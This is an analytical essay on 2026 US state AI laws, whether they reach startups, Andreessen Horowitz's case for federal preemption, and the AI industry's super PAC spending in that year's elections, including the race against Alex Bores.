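The case against laws that reach beyond a state's borders is less settled. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on insulin prices because it controlled sales between companies elsewhere. A disclosure law interferes less with out-of-state business than a price control does, but a developer in Seattle might still object if New York required a report on work it did there.

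By April 2026 Andreessen Horowitz was emphasizing a different problem, the lack of data. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) wrote that judges "almost never have the data" to balance costs against benefits. They proposed that every state AI bill include an estimate of its costs and benefits, that federal economists review state laws, and that companies voluntarily and anonymously report their compliance costs. The first two proposals would be useful whatever one thinks of preemption, but voluntary reports would probably come mostly from companies with complaints. The larger problem for Andreessen Horowitz is that its own argument about startups depends on the same missing data.

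### Which laws would reach a startup?

A hypothetical startup has $20 million in yearly revenue and 60 employees. It trained its own model with 10^24 computing operations and sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants. Some of its customers hire in Colorado.

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The startup's model used a hundredth of that, so neither law requires anything of it. If a rented chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the startup's training run took about 700,000 chip-hours and cost $1.4 million. A run at the threshold would cost about $140 million, or seven years of the startup's revenue. Few startups could pay that now, though cheaper chips will lower the cost.

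Colorado's SB 189 does apply to the startup, because it covers hiring and has no exemption based on revenue, staff or computing power. From January 1, 2027, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires the startup to give its customers a description of the tool's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of data used to train it, its limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. The startup must also notify customers of important updates and keep records for three years. xAI's lawsuit could delay that start date, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May.

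If the startup uses the tool to hire its own staff in Colorado, it also has duties as an employer. It must tell applicants about the tool in advance, explain the tool's role within 30 days of rejecting someone, and offer a way to correct wrong data. It must also offer human review where that is "commercially reasonable". The law firm Alston & Bird pointed out that the new act lacks the small-business exemption from some duties of this kind that was in the act it replaced.

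The table shows what would change if the startup trained a much larger model and later became a much larger company.

| Law | Startup as described | Same revenue, model above 10^26 operations | Model above 10^26 operations, revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nothing | A short public report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days; no misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Also a published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, and regular reports to the state on risks from internal use |
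| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nothing | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Much the same as California, plus a registration statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Colorado SB 189 (from January 2027) | Documents for customers, update notices and records | No change | No change |

The frontier laws are fairly light even in the middle column. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies its civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, only to large developers. Both states also shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

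The law is less clear for the many startups that adapt someone else's model instead of training their own. California and New York count both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward a model's computing power, so a startup that made small changes to a very large open model might worry that it had become a frontier developer. It probably would not have, because both laws refer to the computing power that "the person has used", and the startup would have used very little.

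### What compliance costs

No one appears to have published a measurement of what any of these three laws costs a startup. SB 53 has applied only since January, and the other two have not taken effect.

Andreessen Horowitz's only measured comparison comes from privacy law. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study which found that small companies' profits fell by 12% after Europe's privacy law was enacted, while large companies' profits fell by less than 5%. They do not explain the study's method, including how it separated the law's effect from other changes. The result supports the general claim that regulation can burden small firms more than large ones. It is much weaker evidence about SB 53, because Europe's privacy law covers small businesses that handle personal data and SB 53 leaves out nearly all startups. Colorado's law is closer to Europe's because it has no size exemption, though its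 duties are much narrower.

Governments have estimated some of their own costs, which are separate from the costs to startups. A California fiscal analysis estimated that AB 1018 could cost local agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Colorado gave its Department of Law $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time employee for the first year of SB 189. The department seems unlikely to pursue many startups with that budget. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

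### The exemptions and a16z's replies

The obvious objection to the Little Tech argument is that the preemption bills mainly targeted the frontier laws, which mostly do not affect startups. California's legislature intended this, and its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier."

One reply is that thresholds can change. California's findings say that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and need further legislation, and from 2027 a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. Perault and Ramaswamy noted that New York amended the RAISE Act within months to cover distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. But the final act eased the burden on smaller companies. The original version covered models that used more than 10^26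 operations and cost over $100 million in computing power, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers then reserved the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Colorado is better evidence for a16z because it removed an exemption for small businesses, although it cut the duties at the same time.

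Large developers might also pass their compliance costs on to the startups that build on their models, but the amounts look small. If a developer with $500 million in revenue, just enough to trigger the heavier duties, spent $10 million a year on compliance, passing on the whole cost would raise its prices by 2%. A startup that spent $1 million a year on the model would then pay $20,000 more. The increase would be smaller for a larger developer. Perault and Ramaswamy themselves argue that big companies can afford to hold their AI prices steady when compliance costs rise.

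The reply about open models is stronger in principle. Someone who releases a model for anyone to download cannot keep it out of New York, so the strictest state could set the terms for the whole country. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote that "every open source AI model developer" would have to comply with the state proposals of 2025. That is not true of the enacted frontier laws, which apply to an open model only if it crosses the computing threshold. Colorado's law also excludes a company that does not know its component is being used in a hiring or lending tool. This protects open developers but leaves the duties with the startup that turned the component into a hiring tool.

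This creates a problem for how a16z would divide authority between Congress and the states. The only one of the three laws that applies to the startup in the example covers how businesses use AI in decisions about people, which a16z would largely leave to the states to regulate. Preemption on a16z's terms would free frontier developers from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, while a startup selling hiring software might still face different rules in Colorado and elsewhere. Congress could help that startup more by setting one national standard for automated decisions, but that would take away some of the authority over harmful uses that a16z says states should keep.

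Andreessen Horowitz also has money at stake, since it invests in AI companies and gains if they spend less on compliance. It replies in its roadmap that its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it would lose from a boom in unsafe products followed by a bust. This is a fair point about ordinary product quality, but it is less reassuring about catastrophic risks, where most of the harm would fall on people outside the company and investors could lose no more than they had put in. The firm also hopes that some of its startups will pass $500 million in revenue during a fund's life, at which point the heavier duties could apply to them too.

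## How Leading the Future and Meta spent money on elections

Several people and companies arguing for preemption also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, the largest group involved, focused mostly on races for Congress, which could override state AI laws. Meta paid for campaigns in the states, where legislators write those laws. Both used super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them.

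### Leading the Future and its donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and announced more than $100 million in initial funding. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Other donors include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. The group supports Democrats through an arm called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

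In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, said the group wants a "broad, national, consistent framework." Andreessen Horowitz asks for something similar on behalf of startups. Vlasto denied that the group opposes state laws as such, citing its support for the final version of New York's RAISE Act.

Leading the Future's model was Fairshake, a crypto industry super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz had also funded. The Argument recounts that in 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and $10 million to defeat Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California. Any politician who opposed crypto could expect attack ads in the next election, and a few expensive defeats probably made many others cautious. A super PAC like this can succeed by making politicians believe it could end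 their careers, even if it never changes voters' minds about crypto or AI.

Leading the Future's announced totals are well above what its main donors gave. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, and by April 2026 it put the total for itself and its affiliates at more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But a press report on the website of the safety group Encode AI put the amount raised by late June at a little over $75 million, which is about what the Brockmans and the two Andreessen Horowitz founders had given together. The higher totals include affiliated groups and may include pledges.

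At least one pledge was not met in full. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, but they did not give the second half. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff in June 2026 that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time". He wrote that he felt terrible about how the group kept reflecting on the company.

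The Brockmans gave the money, not OpenAI, although news reports have sometimes conflated the two. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) named OpenAI as a backer when the group launched. OpenAI says that Brockman gave in a personal capacity and that the company neither directs the group nor has any visibility into its operations. According to *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* (Gold), Lehane told staff in February 2026 that OpenAI would not donate to such groups because it wanted to keep control of its political spending.

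Despite this distinction, some OpenAI employees saw the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In July, a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. By September, OpenAI was endorsing state safety bills, but the super PAC its president had helped fund was still campaigning for a single national framework.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

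Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, a very Democratic part of Manhattan. Leading the Future spent millions of dollars against him. The group said it supported the law that Governor Hochul signed, but according to CNBC, it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter version.

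In public, the group talked less about the law than about who was funding Bores's campaign. In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026), Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and "dark-money groups" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Bores's primary rivals took up the argument and called him a pawn in a fight between two companies. Bores replied that the race had started with AI donors pledging $10 million to stop him. The order of events supports him, since the groups that backed him entered the race after Leading the Future had targeted him.

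Most of that aid came from Public First, a network set up to counter Leading the Future. It consists of the nonprofit Public First Action and three super PACs. Brad Carson, a former congressman who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, heads the network. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in early 2026 on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition probably matters less than it sounds, because a large gift for public education frees other money for campaigns. Carson said the network had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic's gift.

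Public First has fought attempts to preempt state laws, but Carson told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law. The two networks therefore disagree more about what Congress would have to enact before overriding state AI laws than about whether it should ever override them.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Published totals for the AI money supporting him are higher, ranging from $13 million to $19 million, partly because they cover different groups. The best figure for Public First alone seems to be about $13 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used Federal Election Commission records to calculate that the two networks spent a combined $21.3 million on the race, which leaves about $13 million for Bores. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New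 York Primary* gives the same figure, while Sataua puts it at about $15 million. The $19 million in Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, covers every super PAC that backed Bores on AI safety grounds. One such backer, the crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor Chris Larsen, had pledged about $3.5 million.

On June 23, 2026, Bores lost to another assemblymember, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. He also had the support of the retiring incumbent, Jerry Nadler, as well as Hochul and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg that spent $10 million. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

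Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's loss, and Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, thought the group was quiet because it knew it had not caused the result. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the group got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Carson had said before the vote that his side would "win either way", since Lasher was also good on AI. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought both networks had failed, because Leading the Future had not kept a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat and Public First could not claim to have elected a champion of regulation.

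Calvin may be right about the backlash, but it is hard to separate from the $13 million or more that paid for Bores's side. There is also no good evidence that Leading the Future decided the race, because Lasher was already expected to win. Leading the Future's campaign did very little to change how the district's representative votes on AI. It makes more sense as a warning to other politicians, which is how Kovacevich described much of the spending by both networks.

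### Results across the whole cycle

AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Most of the money went into primaries. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, though its network still had $34 million in the bank. Sledge calculated that contested general-election races had received 5% of the AI networks' direct spending.

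Leading the Future had reasons to hold back, partly because its name had become a liability with some of the candidates it might have helped. In September, about 100 Democratic campaign staffers urged party leaders to refuse its money (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). A person familiar with the group's strategy, quoted in the press report on Encode's site, thought the group was unlikely to run another negative campaign like the one against Bores.

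The table lists some of the other races the two networks spent money on. The figures come from Sataua, Fortune (2026), and White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, open House seat (Democratic primary) | Think Big: over $1 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. Public First's Democratic arm: about $1 million against him | Jackson lost |
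| South Carolina, Senate | American Mission and a pro-data-center super PAC: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | American Mission: $590,000 for Aaron Flint, a Republican | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, in her primary | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Florida, 25th District | Think Big: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat. Public First's Republican arm: $857,000 for his opponent, Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
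| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts, a Republican, in his primary | Ricketts won |

Every Republican in the table except Ricketts lost, regardless of which network backed or opposed them. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that night, so a candidate's party explains these results at least as well as the source of the AI money does.

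The AI industry spent more in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election. White put the total at nearly $4.1 million, and Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) put it at $4.5 million. The winner, Annie Andrews, attacked Graham over the industry's support in ads that called her "Data Center Darline". This seems to have been one of Andrews's best lines, but AI was only part of the case against Graham. The ads also accused her of caring more about the president's data center than about the cost of living.

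Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favorable to AI. This is weaker evidence of a backlash than it looks, because Newsweek did not compare them with the Republicans who kept their seats, and Republicans in Congress generally favor data centers. The ballot measures are better evidence, since voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 of them (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But voters can oppose a nearby data center without having a view on whether Congress or California should regulate frontier models.

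In October, before the election results were in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Win rates alone are weak evidence that the spending worked, because a network can have a near-perfect record if it mostly backs people who were going to win anyway. Think Big, for example, spent $1.1 million on Ritchie Torres and $290,000 on Yvette Clarke, two Democrats who represent safe seats in New York City, according to Citation Needed, White's publication. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, two were still waiting for theirs, and only Jackson had lost. Public First, which has opposing aims, had a similar record, and Bores was the only loser among the candidates it had backed in 11 races.

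Easy races raised Fairshake's overall win rate. Its spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to losing efforts, including the campaign to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

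Spending on a safe seat can still be useful, because a member who is certain to be in Congress next year will vote on preemption and may remember who helped. Primaries in safe districts can also be competitive, because the winner is nearly sure of the seat. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $747,000 on Chris Gober in a crowded Republican primary in Texas, nearly half of all the ad spending on his behalf, and that he won the nomination. Whether such members would vote for preemption on Leading the Future's terms is a better test of the spending than how many of them won.

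### Meta's super PACs in the states

Meta also objects to a patchwork of state laws, but it put its money into influencing who writes those laws, which a company can try if Congress will not override them. Meta committed $65 million to four super PACs, its largest investment in elections so far, according to New York Times reporting relayed in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). Of this, $45 million went to the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to a group that works only in California.

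These groups backed both Democrats and Republicans in primaries, especially in states that were considering AI legislation or moratoriums on data centers. The California group also spent about $1.2 million on Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor. A governor can affect a frontier safety bill more than any single legislator can, as Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047.

Meta then took much of the money back. The American Technology Excellence Project refunded $22 million in July and August, and the California group refunded $3 million in August. That left $40 million of the original $65 million. A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. They came soon after Brockman decided to stop giving. Both could be retreats from an unpopular cause, but Meta may simply have had more money in these groups than it could usefully spend.

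Meta's election spending fits awkwardly with the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Suppose the candidates it backs block AI bills in ten states while ten others pass them. Meta would have fewer laws to comply with, but the rules would differ more from state to state than if all twenty had passed similar ones. OpenAI's reverse federalism would at least make state laws more alike. Meta's spending looks more like an effort to have fewer state rules, which is an ordinary goal for a company but a different one from uniformity.

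In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and other technology executives signed President Trump's "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a voluntary pact for companies to police themselves.

### The charge of intimidation

Bores warned during his campaign that the spending against him would deter other state lawmakers from regulating AI. On the night he lost, he said the donors had "set out to make people afraid to stand up to them" (WYSU, 2026). Larsen said he joined the race because OpenAI had threatened to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation. OpenAI denies any part in Leading the Future's decisions.

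Kovacevich, whose group represents technology companies, describes the strategy the same way the industry's critics do. He told Rogelberg that Leading the Future's message to politicians was that anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input would become a target. The Fairshake model depends on politicians hearing that message. State legislators are probably the most vulnerable to it, because their campaigns usually cost far less than congressional ones and a few hundred thousand dollars can dominate a race.

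Leading the Future's side can reasonably reply that spending against a candidate is normal in American politics. Super PACs also have to report their donors, while Public First Action does not disclose its donors, although Anthropic announced its own gift. In the Bores race, supporters of regulation also outspent its opponents. Kovacevich thought Public First was sending its own signal that politicians who took the lead on AI regulation could count on its help.

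This is a better answer to the complaint that the contest was one-sided than to the complaint about fear. Spending openly doesn't answer the second complaint, because a threat deters people only if they know about it. A legislator considering sponsoring a bill also cannot be sure that anyone will spend money to support them. Bores got his $13 million after he became nationally known as the industry's chief target. Carson planned to spend in 50 to 60 races over the whole cycle, which would leave out nearly all of the country's state legislators.

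There is little evidence that these campaigns have deterred legislators. Illinois enacted the strictest of the three frontier laws in 2026, while the campaigns were under way. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, to drop his AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate, won his race in June, and said he would keep working on AI policy there. These cases can't settle the question, because a legislator who quietly decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record. The campaigns may be more likely to affect what bills contain. Leading the Future accepted the weaker RAISE Act and campaigned against the man who had wanted a stronger one, so a cautious sponsor might well start with a weaker version.
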